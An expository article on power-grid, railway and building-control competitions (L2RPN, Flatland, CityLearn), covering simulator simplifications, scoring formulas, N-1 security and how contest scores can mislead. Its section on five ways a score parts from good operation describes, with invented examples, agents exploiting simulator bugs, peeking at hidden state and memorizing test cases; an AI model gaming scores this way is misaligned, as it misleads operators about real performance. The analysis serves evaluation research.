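# Simulator exploits and real-world transfer in competitions to operate power grids, railways and buildings

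## Competitions to operate infrastructure, and how a score can mislead

Since 2019, grid companies, railways and building researchers have run public competitions in which contestants submit software to operate simulated infrastructure. A simulator computes what a grid, a railway or a building would do after each action, and the organizers rank the entries by a numerical score. Each entry is an agent, a program that observes the system and chooses actions. Some agents learn, some follow hand-written rules, and many combine the two.

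The main series are Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), Flatland and CityLearn. The French transmission grid operator RTE began L2RPN in 2019. Swiss Federal Railways (SBB) and the competition platform AIcrowd began Flatland, a train-dispatching contest, in the same year. CityLearn, from the University of Texas at Austin and the University of Colorado Boulder, is a contest in managing energy storage in buildings. The organizers hope to find methods that will help real operators. The obvious worry is that such contests reward agents for exploiting errors in the simulator, and that the winners would be useless or dangerous in a control room.

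### What a grid operator does

A transmission grid consists of high-voltage lines that meet at substations, where power plants and local distribution networks also connect. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020), a white paper for L2RPN contestants, lists three constraints that operators must meet at all times. No line may carry more than its heat limit allows, voltage must stay close to its nominal value, and generation must match consumption. The L2RPN simulator handles voltage and balance, so the agent only has to manage the line limits.

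Power spreads over all available paths in a grid, and more of it flows where resistance is lower, so operators cannot choose which line carries it. A line that carries too much heats up and sags towards the ground, where the current can jump across and endanger people. Protection equipment therefore disconnects a line that stays overloaded. Its power then moves to the remaining lines and may overload those too. A chain of such disconnections is called a cascading failure, and it can end in a blackout. Engineers track the danger with line loading, which is the flow on a line divided by the most it may carry. A line is overloaded when its loading is above 1.

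The cheapest remedy is a topology action, which means switching a line in or out, or regrouping the connections inside a substation so that one electrical junction becomes two. Topology actions cost almost nothing, but the larger L2RPN test grid, with 118 substations, offers more than 70,000 to choose from. The usual alternative is redispatch, in which the operator pays power plants to change their planned output, and the last resort is cutting off customers. In TU Delft's *Learning to Run a Power Network* (2023), a set of slides from a competition session, Christian Merz of the grid company Elia Group put the cost of redispatch in Germany at €4.2 billion for 2022, nearly double the year before.

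Real operators also follow a rule called N-1 security, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single component. A grid with every line below 1 can still break this rule if the failure of one line would push its neighbor to 1.2, and the operator then has to act before any line fails. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025), a survey of the field, points out that the basic L2RPN rules consider only the grid's current state. Later editions added an opponent, a part of the simulator that disconnects lines without warning. This encourages agents to be cautious but doesn't impose the N-1 rule.

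### Trial and error, and why it needs a simulator

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step *t* the agent observes a state *s*, takes an action *a* and receives a number, the reward *r*. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, so as to raise the expected value of the sum

r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

where the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. One difficulty is credit assignment. A switching decision at noon may cause trouble only at the evening peak, and the training procedure has to connect the two.

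The organizers fix the score, but contestants may train on any reward they like, as Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) explain in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*, their retrospective on the 2020 contest. For instance, a contestant whose entry will be ranked on cost may train it on spare capacity on the power lines, because that number gives useful feedback every five minutes.

No grid company can let an agent learn by trial and error on its own lines, and Kelly and colleagues rule it out. An untrained agent tries actions more or less at random, and on a real grid it would have to learn from blackouts. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2019) found in *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* that, on the small grid of the first L2RPN contest, an agent that did nothing fared much better than one that acted randomly. Time is another obstacle, since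 contestants in 2020 received hundreds of years of simulated production and consumption to train on.

Railways face the same problem. SBB runs more than 10,000 trains and carries almost 1.2 million passengers on a typical day. A dispatching error made as part of learning would strand some of those passengers.

### One time step in L2RPN

Since 2020 the contest has run on Grid2Op, an open-source platform from RTE. A scenario usually covers one week in 2,016 five-minute steps. In an invented example, it is six o'clock on a winter evening.

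1. Observation. The agent receives the flow on every line, production and consumption at every substation, the current connections, and how long any disconnected line has been out. One line that may carry 500 amperes carries 540, so its loading is 1.08.
2. Action. The agent decides to split a nearby substation into two junctions. Before committing itself it may try out candidates with a function that estimates an action's effect on the grid. Grid2Op then checks the choice against the rules. By default an agent may change one substation and one line per step, and equipment that it has just switched needs a cooldown before the agent can use it again.
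3. Power-flow calculation. The simulator solves the equations of alternating current for the new connections, using the production and consumption of the next five minutes.
4. Next state. The line falls to 0.93, while a neighboring line climbs from 0.80 to 0.97. Had the agent waited too long, the simulator would have disconnected the overloaded line and recalculated all the flows. If a consumer or a power plant loses its connection, the scenario ends at once.
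5. Score. The organizers add up the cost of operation over the whole scenario, including energy lost in the lines, redispatch and any blackout. Splitting the substation adds nothing to the bill, apart from a small change in losses.

In the 2020 contest, the organizers converted that cost to a scale on which an immediate blackout scored −100, an agent that did nothing scored 0, and surviving to the end of the week scored 80. An agent could reach 100 by cutting operating costs by a further 20 percent. The final ranking used the average score over 24 weeks that contestants had never seen.

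### The editions of L2RPN

Many of the simulator's simplifications were deliberate. The organizers of the first contest wanted scenarios to be realistic, but also possible for an agent to finish and interesting to play, and they acknowledged the tension between these aims. They left out line failures and maintenance because on a grid of 14 substations either would usually have made a scenario impossible to survive. They also set the line limits by hand so that overloads appeared on the critical lines about 3 percent of the time when nobody intervened. Later editions restored some of the missing difficulty.

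| Edition | Test grid | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 (IJCNN conference) | 14 substations | The basic task, with topology actions only |
| 2020 (WCCI conference) | 36 substations | A larger grid and planned maintenance |
| 2020 (NeurIPS conference) | 36 substations in one track, 118 in the other | Redispatch; an opponent in the first track, an unknown share of renewables in the second |
| 2021 (ICAPS conference), "with trust" | 36 substations | Alarms to a human operator |
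| 2022 (WCCI conference) | 118 substations | A power mix for a carbon-neutral 2050; batteries |
| 2023, TU Delft | 118 substations | Nothing new: a rerun on the 2022 simulator |
| 2023, Paris Region | 118 substations in three zones | Alerts about lines whose loss the agent could not handle; carbon emissions; a test on a second simulator |

RTE's *External Contributions*, a list of past entries, numbers five contests up to 2022. In the 2021 contest, the organizers' goal changed from agents that work alone to an assistant for operators. Marot (2022), in a presentation of RTE's plans, concluded that agents working alone were still far from perfect, and that operators would neither trust nor deploy them. *Learning to run a power network with trust* models the operator's attention as a budget that shrinks with every alarm. Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues (2022) designed the 2022 contest to test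 whether the French power system could be run under RTE's long-term scenarios.

The two contests of 2023 are easy to confuse. TU Delft, a Dutch university, held its rerun over the summer with 12 teams and a first prize of €1,500. BYZ-UCSC won with a score of 58.98. RTE and the Île-de-France regional government held the other contest, whose prize was a grant of up to €500,000 for a research project with RTE, according to Jumelages et Partenariats' *France/Ile-de-France Region and RTE launch the IA Challenge for Energy Transition* (2023).

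Accounts differ on who won the Paris Region contest. *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper by the contestant Artelys, reports that Artelys came first on the final hidden scenarios, by 64.96 to 64.11. The survey by van der Sar and colleagues ranks another firm, La Javaness, first and Artelys second, but it wrongly lists both firms under the Delft rerun. Scores from the two events are not comparable, because the Paris Region score also counted renewable energy and the quality of the alerts.

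No L2RPN edition seems to have followed. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) uses RTE's platform for a standing benchmark in which several agents share control of one grid. RTE and its partners have also started a new series of contests around data from the real French grid. LF Energy (2026), an open-source foundation, announced the first for September 2026. Entrants will produce realistic synthetic data on power injections rather than build agents to operate a grid.

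### Trains and buildings

SBB already had a detailed simulator of its network when it started Flatland. Mohanty, Nygren and colleagues (2020) explain in *Flatland-RL* that it was too slow for testing many new ideas, so they built a much simpler world and planned to transfer good methods back to the detailed simulator. Flatland's railway is a grid of square cells, each with room for one train. A train can go forward, turn left, turn right, stop, or carry on as before, and it never has more than two directions to choose from. Trains run at different speeds and sometimes break down, and all of them must reach their destinations with as little total delay as possible. In the standard reward, each train loses a point for every step before it arrives, and all trains gain a point once the last one arrives.

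Flatland contestants choose what their agents observe. The organizers supply two ready-made views, a map of the entire network and a tree that follows the track ahead from switch to switch and records distances, other trains and possible conflicts. Contestants may also build their own view from the full internal state of the simulator. The series is still running. Egli (2026), in *Flatland-rl*, invited entries in May 2026 for a new round within AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for infrastructure networks.

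CityLearn agents control chilled-water tanks, hot-water tanks and batteries to flatten a neighborhood's electricity demand. Every hour, an agent receives data such as the time, the weather and how full each store is, and decides how much to charge or discharge. The 2020 contest covered simulated neighborhoods in four climate zones.

*CityLearn* (Vázquez-Canteli, Dey and colleagues, 2020) keeps its simulator fast by calculating each building's heating and cooling needs in advance. This works only if the agent's actions cannot change the indoor temperature, so a backup controller overrides any action that would leave a building short of heating or cooling. The designers present this as a benefit because agents can try to reshape the demand curve without risking the occupants' comfort.

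### Five ways a high score can part from good operation

A high score may fail to carry over to the real system for quite different reasons. The examples here are invented.

- The simulator leaves out a hazard or a cost. An agent lets a line run at a loading of 0.99 through a storm, because simulated storms never bring lines down.
- The score omits something operators value. An agent regroups the same substation forty times a day, at no charge for worn switches or for the staff who have to keep track.
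- The agent has access that only a simulator allows. A train agent looks up in the simulator's memory which train will break down in ten minutes.
- The software has a fault. A sign error lets a battery give out more energy than went in, and a building agent cycles it all night.
- The agent is fitted to the test cases. An agent stores the switching plans that worked in the test weeks and replays them by date.

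The word "exploit" is more useful with a narrow meaning than as a label for all of these behaviors. A simulator exploit is behavior that raises the score *only* because the simulator or its scoring differs from the real task. One can test for it by removing that difference, changing nothing else, and running the agent again. If the whole advantage disappears, the behavior was an exploit. If part of it survives, the agent was solving a simplified version of the real problem, and how much of its skill would transfer, or hold up in the real setting, still has to be measured. An exploit need not involve cheating, since a learning agent can stumble on one without its author noticing.

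The battery trick is clearly an exploit, because the gain disappears once the sign error is fixed. The replayed switching plan is also an exploit, because it is useless in any other week. Hidden test scenarios like those of L2RPN guard against that kind of memorizing. They are less effective against close tuning to one artificial grid, which is a problem of weak transfer rather than an exploit. In 2020 the organizers drew the practice weeks and the final weeks from the same statistical distribution, so an agent tuned this way could still do well on weeks it had never seen.

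An agent's access to the simulator has to be judged by what a real operator could have. No dispatcher knows about a breakdown in advance, so the train agent that looks it up is exploiting the simulator. Using the position and speed of every train is legitimate, because a dispatcher can know them. It is also legitimate to use the L2RPN function that tries out an action, which Marot and colleagues compare to the check that operators make before they act. Contestants who relied on it were doing the task as the organizers had set it, however much its accuracy helped them.

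When a simulator omits a hazard, or its score omits something operators care about, the resulting strategies are mostly reasonable too. The agent that holds a line at 0.99 avoids needless switching, which has some value on any real grid on a calm day. The agent that switches forty times does relieve overloads. If the simulator included storms or penalized switching, both agents would lose part of their lead, but probably not all of it. Neither is safe to deploy, and in practice they may cause more trouble than the battery trick, which correcting one line of code would end.

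An omission from the score can still lead to an exploit in the strict sense. If a score counted only electricity, a building agent could save it by letting the rooms overheat. Adding comfort to the score would show that the entire saving came from failing to do the job. CityLearn prevents this by making a backup controller responsible for comfort instead of the agent, so a good CityLearn score is no evidence that the agent would keep anyone comfortable without the backup.

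## Faults and limits that the grid simulator leaves out

Judging whether an agent exploited the L2RPN simulator, Grid2Op, requires knowing where the simulator differs from a real grid. Grid2Op calculates power flows realistically for the connections it is given. Its simplifications are mostly in the rules around that calculation: which failures can occur, what counts as safe, what the agent can see, and how long an overload may last. The fullest critique is in *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a set of standard tasks built on Grid2Op. The team includes staff of the grid companies RTE, Germany's 50Hertz and Britain's National Grid ESO. The paper presents the benchmark as a first step and lists what would have to become more realistic before anyone could build a deployable agent on it.

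### Safe now, unsafe after one failure

The largest gap concerns N-1 security. Suppose two parallel lines are the only connection between a power plant and a city, and each carries 60 MW of the 100 MW it is allowed. Both have a loading of 0.6, so the grid is safe under Grid2Op's basic rules. Most L2RPN agents would not look for an action here, because they do nothing until a line's loading reaches an activation threshold, usually above 0.9. If a storm then brings down one line, the other has to carry all 120 MW and its loading jumps to 1.2. An operator who follows the N-1 rule would have considered the grid insecure before the storm, because losing either line would overload the other, and would have moved at least 20 MW elsewhere.

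For *n* identical parallel lines, each with a limit *L*, the two rules set different ceilings on the total power *P*:

- basic rules: P ≤ nL
- N-1 security: P ≤ (n − 1)L

With two lines, the simulator allows 200 MW and the N-1 rule allows 100 MW. With five lines, the limits are 500 MW and 400 MW, so the difference matters most where few lines serve an area.

In a meshed grid the power from a failed line spreads unevenly. Engineers describe this with a line outage distribution factor, d_jk, which is the share of line *k*'s flow that moves to line *j* when *k* fails. To a good approximation, N-1 security for lines requires

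|f_j + d_jk · f_k| ≤ L_j for every pair of lines j and k,

where f is the flow before the failure. The basic rules only require |f_j| ≤ L_j. In the example d is 1, and 60 + 60 = 120 MW breaks the limit. An agent that learns under the basic rules never pays for leaving the grid in such a state.

### What else the simulator permits

Depending on its settings, Grid2Op lets a line stay overloaded for two or three steps before disconnecting it, which gives the agent 10 to 15 minutes to find a remedy. Only an extreme overload, such as twice the limit, disconnects the line immediately. The delay has a physical basis, since real lines take time to heat up. But Marchesini and colleagues object that real operators do everything they can to prevent overheating, and they suggest penalizing overloads that an agent fails to deal with.

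Agents can use these settings in a way that comes close to an exploit. A line that trips from overload stays out of service for at least ten steps, so an agent can gain by switching the line off just before it trips. Van der Sar and colleagues tested a rule that does this whenever a trial calculation shows a benefit. Even with an opponent cutting lines, their trained agents used the rule only about once in a hundred scenarios, and it made no clear difference to their results. The rule also resembles real practice, since operators may disconnect a line by hand to save it from permanent damage.

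**Voltage and power balance.** The simulator handles voltage and power balance itself, so an agent may send power on a long detour without checking whether voltage will sag at the far end, as a real operator would have to. Agents also can't control voltage or deliberately cut consumption. Marot and colleagues examined the test weeks that no agent survived in the 2020 contest with line attacks, and judged two of them nearly impossible without one of these tools.

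Grid2Op also calculates only the steady flows that follow an action, so events in the first seconds after a switch cannot make an agent fail. In *MARL2Grid-TR*, Marchesini and colleagues note that the simulator omits fast transients and the detailed behavior of protection equipment and of inverters, the electronics that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid.

**Complete observation.** At every step the agent receives the exact state of the entire grid. Operators in real control centers see less, especially of neighboring networks. The evidence so far doesn't suggest that agents owe their success to seeing the whole grid. On the 14-substation grid, van der Sar and colleagues found that agents given only the line loadings completed 92.8 percent of scenarios, while agents also given production, consumption and the grid's connections completed 78.6 percent. But the loadings still covered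 every line and contained no measurement errors.

*MARL2Grid-TR* goes further by dividing the grid into zones and letting each agent see little beyond its own substations. On two years of test data for the 14-substation grid, Marchesini and colleagues found that a team of such agents kept the grid running 79 percent of the time on average, compared with 38 percent for a single agent that saw the whole grid. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing less, because each agent in the team also had fewer actions to choose from. When the task was to adjust power plants on the 118-substation grid, the single agent did better, keeping the grid running 67 percent of the time compared with the team's 58 percent.

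Grid2Op represents the wear from switching only through cooldowns and a limit on actions per step, so equipment has no lasting wear once its cooldown ends. Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge that how often an operator could safely switch the same component is debated. The best agents of 2020 mostly switched sparingly. Across 24 test weeks, Marot and colleagues counted 299 substation reconfigurations by the winner, or about a dozen a week, and more than 70 percent of the leading agents' interventions consisted of a single reconfiguration. However, the third-placed agent sometimes made up to 15 reconfigurations in a row, involving as many as seven substations.

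In the contests, an agent could connect any line, power plant or consumer to either of two busbars in a substation, the metal bars that act as electrical junctions. Marchesini and colleagues point out that real operators cannot switch every element to every busbar, and that a substation can connect only a limited number of components. An agent may therefore find a configuration that works very well in the simulator but is impossible in a real substation. Some real substations also have more than two busbars. Recent versions of Grid2Op can model this, but van der Sar and colleagues knew of no study that had used the option by 2025.

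The remaining criticisms in *RL2Grid* concern scale and detail. Real transmission grids can have thousands of busbars, while the largest test grid has 118 substations. Production and consumption data in Grid2Op are synthetic. The simulator treats all maintenance alike, although some requires people on site and some allows remote switching. It also does not make clear how much control a grid operator has over the batteries, which often belong to someone else. Grid companies also differ in whether they plan switching and redispatch together or separately.

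### Why it paid to wait

If the simulator did not penalize risk-taking, agents should do better by letting lines run close to their limits. Results from van der Sar and colleagues appear at first to show this. The researchers trained agents on the 14-substation grid with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, and varied the activation threshold. The scenarios lasted four weeks and had no opponent, and each figure is an average over five training runs.

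| Threshold in training | Threshold in the test | Scenarios completed | Different actions used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 13.0% | 77 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 46.6% | 43 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 78.6% | 28 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 91.6% | 17 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 92.6% | 14 |

On a grid without surprise failures, an agent can get away with waiting until a line reaches 99 percent of its limit before acting, reckless as that sounds. A more ordinary explanation for the high threshold is that an agent with a low one acts more often, and if it chooses badly, each needless action is another chance to do damage.

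Several results support this second explanation. The agents in the third and fourth rows were the same, except that those in the fourth row intervened later. Agents that had trained at 0.99 but had to act from 0.80 upwards survived only 17.8 percent of the time, less than the 20.9 percent for an agent that did nothing. They had no practice at such low loadings, and their interventions made matters worse. The agents that waited longer also did not depend on tolerated overloads to survive. Lines were overloaded in about 0.009 percent of steps, or less than one step in four weeks, and the figure was almost the same at a threshold of 0.95.

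The strongest evidence comes from agents that chose their actions better, because waiting no longer gave them an advantage. A "greedy" program, which tries every action in the simulator and takes the one that leaves the lowest maximum loading, completed all scenarios with a threshold of 0.95. An agent that combined the best settings from the separate experiments completed 94.0 percent of scenarios at a threshold of 0.99 and 96.3 percent at 0.95, with fewer overloads at the lower threshold.

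*RL2Grid* supports the same interpretation with different agents. On the 14-substation grid, Marchesini and colleagues compared agents that acted at every step with agents that stayed idle while all lines were below 95 percent. The idle rule raised average survival from 74 to 99 percent for PPO, and from 7 to 86 percent for deep Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-term value of each action. In *MARL2Grid-TR*, however, the same rule reduced survival to about 20 percent for teams of agents that had reached 84 percent without it. Marchesini and colleagues think the rule gave the agents too few chances to practice coordinated switching.

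A high threshold therefore looks more like a remedy for poor choices than a simulator exploit, but that doesn't make it acceptable in a control room. None of these experiments tested the grid for N-1 security, and a threshold on present loading is the wrong way to check for it. In the example of the two parallel lines, agents with thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99 would both miss the danger.

### The opponent as a substitute for N-1

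The organizers added an opponent to make up for the missing failures. In the 2020 contest, it was a simple hand-written program that disconnected one of the most heavily loaded lines at random times. The agent had to wait a few hours before it could reconnect the line, and in the meantime it had to relieve any overloads the loss had caused.

This approximates N-1 security only loosely, for three reasons. First, the opponent tests only a sample of the possible failures. The 36-substation grid has 59 lines and a week has 2,016 steps, so there are almost 119,000 combinations of a line and a step at which it could fail. N-1 security covers all of them, but an opponent that struck once a day would test only seven. Second, the opponent cuts only lines, while a real grid must also withstand the loss of a power plant. Third, the agent gets a chance to fix the problem after the attack. If the opponent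 cut one of the two parallel lines, the agent would have 10 to 15 minutes to bring the other down from 120 MW. An agent that managed this would pass, even though the grid was not N-1 secure before the attack.

In other ways the opponent can be harsher than the N-1 rule. It may attack a line while another is out for maintenance, and some lines are so important that no switching can make up for their loss. Van der Sar and colleagues cite another team that found the 14-substation grid almost inoperable without certain lines, and therefore took those lines off the opponent's list.

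Their own experiments had this problem. With an opponent on the 14-substation grid, no agent completed a scenario. PPO agents trained with the opponent survived 5.7 percent of the steps on average, or 39 hours of a four-week scenario, and those trained without it survived 4.7 percent, or 32 hours. The greedy program, which was flawless without attacks, lasted about 61 hours. The rule to reconnect lines as soon as possible mattered more than training against attacks. When the researchers removed it, survival among the opponent-trained agents fell from 5.7 to 2.5 percent.

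In the reverse test, which had no opponent, agents that had trained with one completed 35.4 percent of scenarios, against 78.6 percent for the others. The experiment is too weak to establish that robust agents do worse in a forgiving simulator, or that contests without failures would select against them. The two groups trained with different settings for the learning algorithm, and the researchers found elsewhere that such settings could change results substantially. Judging by their training curve, the opponent-trained agents also appear to have hardly learned, and five times as much training brought little improvement. Their scenarios usually ended within two days, so they probably saw few of the situations that arise later in a month. Changing only the threshold, from 0.95 to 0.99, raised their completion rate without an opponent from 35.4 to 68.0 percent.

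The experiments show that the task favors different agents depending on whether it includes an opponent. The researchers tried a list of just nine switching actions, which experts had selected for robustness. The list increased survival from 5.7 to 6.9 percent among agents that trained and ran with the opponent, but cut the completion rate from 78.6 to 27.0 percent among those that trained and ran without one.

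### The 2020 cross-test

The contests offer a better test, because their opponent was hard but beatable. Only the second of the two 2020 contests on the 36-substation grid had an opponent. The organizers later ran leading agents from both contests under each contest's conditions, and Marot and colleagues report the scores.

| Agent | Built for | Score without attacks | Score with attacks | Share of score lost |
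|---|---|---|---|---|
| zenghsh3 (Baidu) | first contest | 58.21 | 19.10 | 67% |
| rl_agent (Baidu), winner of the second contest | second contest | 71.21 | 61.05 | 14% |
| binbinchen (Huawei) | second contest | 63.97 | 52.42 | 18% |
| lujixiang | second contest | 73.73 | 45.00 | 39% |
| Reconnects lines and does nothing else | baseline | 25.75 | 10.76 | 58% |

The score of the agent from the first contest fell by two thirds, from 58.21 to 19.10, when lines began to fail. Its behavior doesn't meet the test for a simulator exploit because part of its advantage survived. It still scored well above the 0 for doing nothing, and above the 10.76 of the program that only reconnects lines. The agent had learned something about running a grid, but much of it depended on lines staying in service. This is weak transfer, which couldn't be detected from the score of 58.21 alone.

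The ranking also changed, with the agent lujixiang falling from first place without attacks to third with them, 16 points behind the winner. Anyone who had used the results without attacks to choose an agent for a grid where lines fail would have picked the wrong one.

Training with the opponent did not visibly hurt performance here. All three agents from the second contest beat the older agent even without attacks, the opposite of what happened on the 14-substation grid. Marot and colleagues overstate the case when they credit the opponent for this and describe it as the only difference between the two contests. Van der Sar and colleagues record that the second contest also introduced redispatch, and the teams had several more months to improve their methods. Redispatch cannot explain all of the improvement, since binbinchen relied on topology actions and still lost only 18 percent of its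 score. But the table does not show how much of the improvement came from the opponent and how much from better engineering.

Early on a December morning in one test week, the opponent cut a very-high-voltage line that supplied a large share of consumption in one corner of the grid. Over the next four hours the winning agent, rl_agent, took 20 actions at seven substations, some in sequences of three to five that Marot and colleagues thought human operators could not work out. It was the only agent to get through the attack, but it failed at a later one that they thought a human could most probably have handled.

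### Adding N-1 checks

Later contestants began to build N-1 security into their agents' training. The usual method is imitation learning, in which a slow but thorough program, the "teacher", picks actions in many situations and a neural network learns to copy it. According to the survey by van der Sar and colleagues, the agent from La Javaness, one of the two leading firms in the Paris Region contest, had three teachers. The first looked for the best action when a line was overloaded, and the second looked for the best action after an attack. The third, the only one that worked preventively as the N-1 rule requires, looked for actions that would limit the damage from an attack that had not yet happened. Training on its choices made the agent more likely to prefer secure configurations, but could not guarantee that the grid would be secure at any given moment.

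Another approach is to remove risky actions from the agent's list. Van der Sar and colleagues did this on the 14-substation grid by applying an N-1 criterion, which left 73 actions, compared with 133 in their standard list. Agents that trained and ran with the opponent survived slightly longer, for 6.7 percent of steps instead of 5.7. Without an opponent, the completion rate fell from 78.6 to 53.6 percent, although the shorter list did better under other training settings. Some drop is to be expected, because the filter removes actions that are harmless as long as nothing fails.

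The most direct solution would be to check every possible failure at every step. Marchesini and colleagues call for future simulators to do this, or to use an opponent that adapts to the weaknesses of the agent under test. But comparing 1,000 candidate actions on the 118-substation grid, which has 186 lines, would take 186,000 power-flow calculations for the line failures alone. A real operator has minutes to decide and can narrow down the candidates first. In the second 2020 contest, an entry had 30 minutes of running time for 24 complete weeks, or about 37 milliseconds per step, so the time limit discouraged the checks that operators consider essential.

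The newer benchmarks still lack explicit N-1 security. *RL2Grid* added formal limits on overloads, unmet demand and splitting the grid into separate islands, but these apply only to the grid's current state, not its state after a component fails. In *MARL2Grid-TR*, lines still fail at random, and Marchesini and colleagues list N-1 security among future improvements.

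## How the scoring rules shaped the agents

The first L2RPN score, in 2019, measured spare capacity on the power lines. Marot and colleagues define the margin of a line as

margin = max(0, 1 − line loading)

and at every five-minute step each of the grid's 20 lines earns

1 − (1 − margin)²

The score for the step is the sum over all lines. An illegal action earns zero for that step, and a blackout at any point cuts the score of the whole scenario to zero.

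A line within its limit scores 1 minus the square of its loading. Two lines with loadings of 0.9 and 0.3 score 0.19 + 0.91 = 1.10. If an agent reroutes power so that both lines are at 0.6, they score 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28. The same reduction in loading adds more to the score on a busy line. Going from 0.9 to 0.8 adds 0.17, while going from 0.3 to 0.2 adds only 0.05. The organizers wanted agents to relieve the busiest lines because those lines limit how much more power a grid can carry. They also expected larger margins to reduce energy losses and slow the aging of equipment.

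Any overloaded line has a margin of zero and earns zero, so an agent that brings a line's loading from 1.5 down to 1.01 gets no credit for the improvement. The formula can even favor an overload. If an agent can either hold two lines at 0.9 each or let one rise to 1.5 while the other falls to 0.3, the first choice earns 0.38 and the second 0.91. The second is a mistake only because the overloaded line will soon disconnect and may start a blackout, which a learning agent has to discover by trial and error.

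One finalist, LearningRL, therefore trained its agent on its own reward, which heavily penalized overloads. The agent first practiced in an easy mode without blackouts, where it could encounter many different situations, and later moved to the contest rules. It finished every test scenario but acted on only two of the 14 substations. Marot and colleagues consider this a bit restrictive and suggest that a less severe reward might have changed it.

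### Playing for survival

The final ranking used ten hidden scenarios of one to three days. If the scenarios were equally long, an agent that blacked out in one would have to score 11 percent more in the other nine to compensate. Contestants concentrated on avoiding blackouts and did little to improve the margins. The agent Lebron James took no action as long as every loading was below 0.8. An expert system called Smart Dispatcher tried to raise its score continuously, but it switched back and forth erratically when the grid was busy. Marot and colleagues suspect it caused some of its own overloads, and it blacked out in one test scenario.

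The agents Lebron James and LearningRL finished all ten test scenarios. The organizers then ran the agents on a larger batch of month-long scenarios that contestants had received for training. Lebron James failed 5 and LearningRL failed 11. Smart Dispatcher, which had done worse than LearningRL in the contest, failed 9. The ten test scenarios together covered at most 30 days, about as much as one scenario in the larger batch, so finishing all ten was weak evidence of reliability.

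### The best possible score

A raw score doesn't show how much better an agent could have done. After the contest, the organizers calculated a near-maximum score for each test scenario with a method they call an oracle. They chose 13 substation configurations and four lines that seemed useful to switch, and combined these into thousands of possible grid layouts. They ran every layout through the whole scenario and recorded its score at each step. Then they searched for the sequence of layouts with the highest total score, allowing only the switches that the rules permitted. This sequence sometimes leaves out the highest-scoring layout for a step, because an agent could not have reached it in time.

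The oracle knows the future, which no agent does, so its score is a yardstick and not a realistic target. The organizers used it to rescale the results:

normalized score = (agent − do-nothing) / (oracle − do-nothing)

The result is multiplied by 100, so an agent that does nothing scores 0 and the oracle scores 100. For the do-nothing reference, the organizers switched off the disconnection of overloaded lines so that the comparison covered only margins. Lebron James, which intervened sparingly, scored between 47 and 93 on the ten scenarios and averaged 72. Smart Dispatcher, which switched constantly, scored between −10.5 and 72.5 and averaged 43.

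The agent Lebron James captured almost three quarters of the available gain with few actions, so Marot and colleagues' conclusion that the agents did not optimize the flows well seems a little harsh in its case. The oracle switched something every two or three steps, or every 10 to 15 minutes. The score did not penalize this, but a grid company would have to pay for the wear and the extra supervision. A real operator would therefore not want to close all of the remaining gap to the oracle.

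### From spare capacity to cost

In 2020, the organizers replaced spare capacity with the cost of operation. CodaLab's *L2RPN NEURIPS 2020* (2020), the official rules page, gives three formulas, in which *p* is the market price of electricity:

- energy losses: E_loss × p
- redispatch: 2 × E_redispatch × p
- blackout: unserved consumption × p × β, with β greater than 1

The losses are each line's resistance times its current squared, summed over all lines. The factor of 2 is there because the grid company pays both the plant that raises its output and the one that lowers it. After a blackout, the third cost applies for the rest of the scenario, since the grid never restarts.

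The organizers then converted the total to the scale from −100 to 100. A score of 80 corresponds to the cost of a theoretical controller that only reconnects lines after maintenance, on a grid where overloaded lines never disconnect. An agent that survives at a higher cost scores slightly less than 80. Between the fixed points of −100, 0, 80 and 100, the score falls linearly as the cost rises.

In an invented example, a week of normal operation costs 20 and a week-long blackout costs 1,000. With an agent that does nothing, the grid blacks out halfway through the week.

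| Outcome | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Blackout at the start | 1,000 | −100 |
| Do nothing, blackout halfway | 510 | 0 |
| Blackout after three quarters of the week | 265 | 40 |
| Survival at twice the normal cost | 40 | 77 |
| Survival at the normal cost | 20 | 80 |
| Survival at 10 percent below the normal cost | 18 | 90 |
| Survival at 20 percent below the normal cost | 16 | 100 |

Keeping the grid running for another quarter of the week earned 40 points, while doubling the operating cost lost only about three. The scale was steeper below the normal cost, where saving just 2 earned ten points. Efficiency mattered even more in weeks that a do-nothing agent could survive, because finishing at the do-nothing cost earned 0 and an agent could score above that only by reducing losses.

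### The 20 points nobody won

Marot and colleagues report in their retrospective that no team won the last 20 points, and they wonder how hard this part of the task was. Contestants had already been warned on CodaLab that a score of 100 might be out of reach. Agents were also far from reliably keeping the grid running. In the contest with line attacks, the leading agents all failed to finish the same nine of the 24 test weeks, and the winner scored 59.26. So a team with limited time had more to gain from preventing blackouts than from trimming losses.

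An error in the scoring program may be another reason. To find the cost that earns 100, the program has to calculate the energy losses, which are production minus consumption. In RTE's *Source code for grid2op.utils.l2rpn_2020_scores*, the line that should load the production data loads the consumption data a second time. The difference is always zero, so an agent would have to run the grid at no cost to reach 100. In the example above, a saving of 20 percent would then earn 84 points instead of 100. RTE says this program computes the same score as in the 2020 contests, but the contest server may have run a different version. If it ran the same one, contestants could have won only part of the last 20 points.

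Later agents have not come close either. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) uses the same scale on the 2022 test grid. Seven of the agents it compares averaged between 37 and 42 points, and the best of these survived a median of 1,263 of 2,016 steps.

Another weakness of the scale was its steepness near zero. If doing nothing leads to a blackout after 15 steps, an agent that lasts 12 steps scores about −20, although it failed only three steps (15 minutes) earlier. Marot and colleagues found that agents could lose up to 20 points over a few steps, and thought a gentler scale would represent the agents' performance better.

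### Training on survival alone

The Baidu team, which won the second 2020 contest, ignored cost in training. According to Marot and colleagues, it rewarded the agent only for how long it survived, the simplest reward that any leading team used. *Action Set Based Policy Optimization for Safe Power Grid Management* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) describes the agent. A neural network proposes 100 actions, and the agent simulates them in Grid2Op and takes the one that leaves the lowest maximum line loading, regardless of cost.

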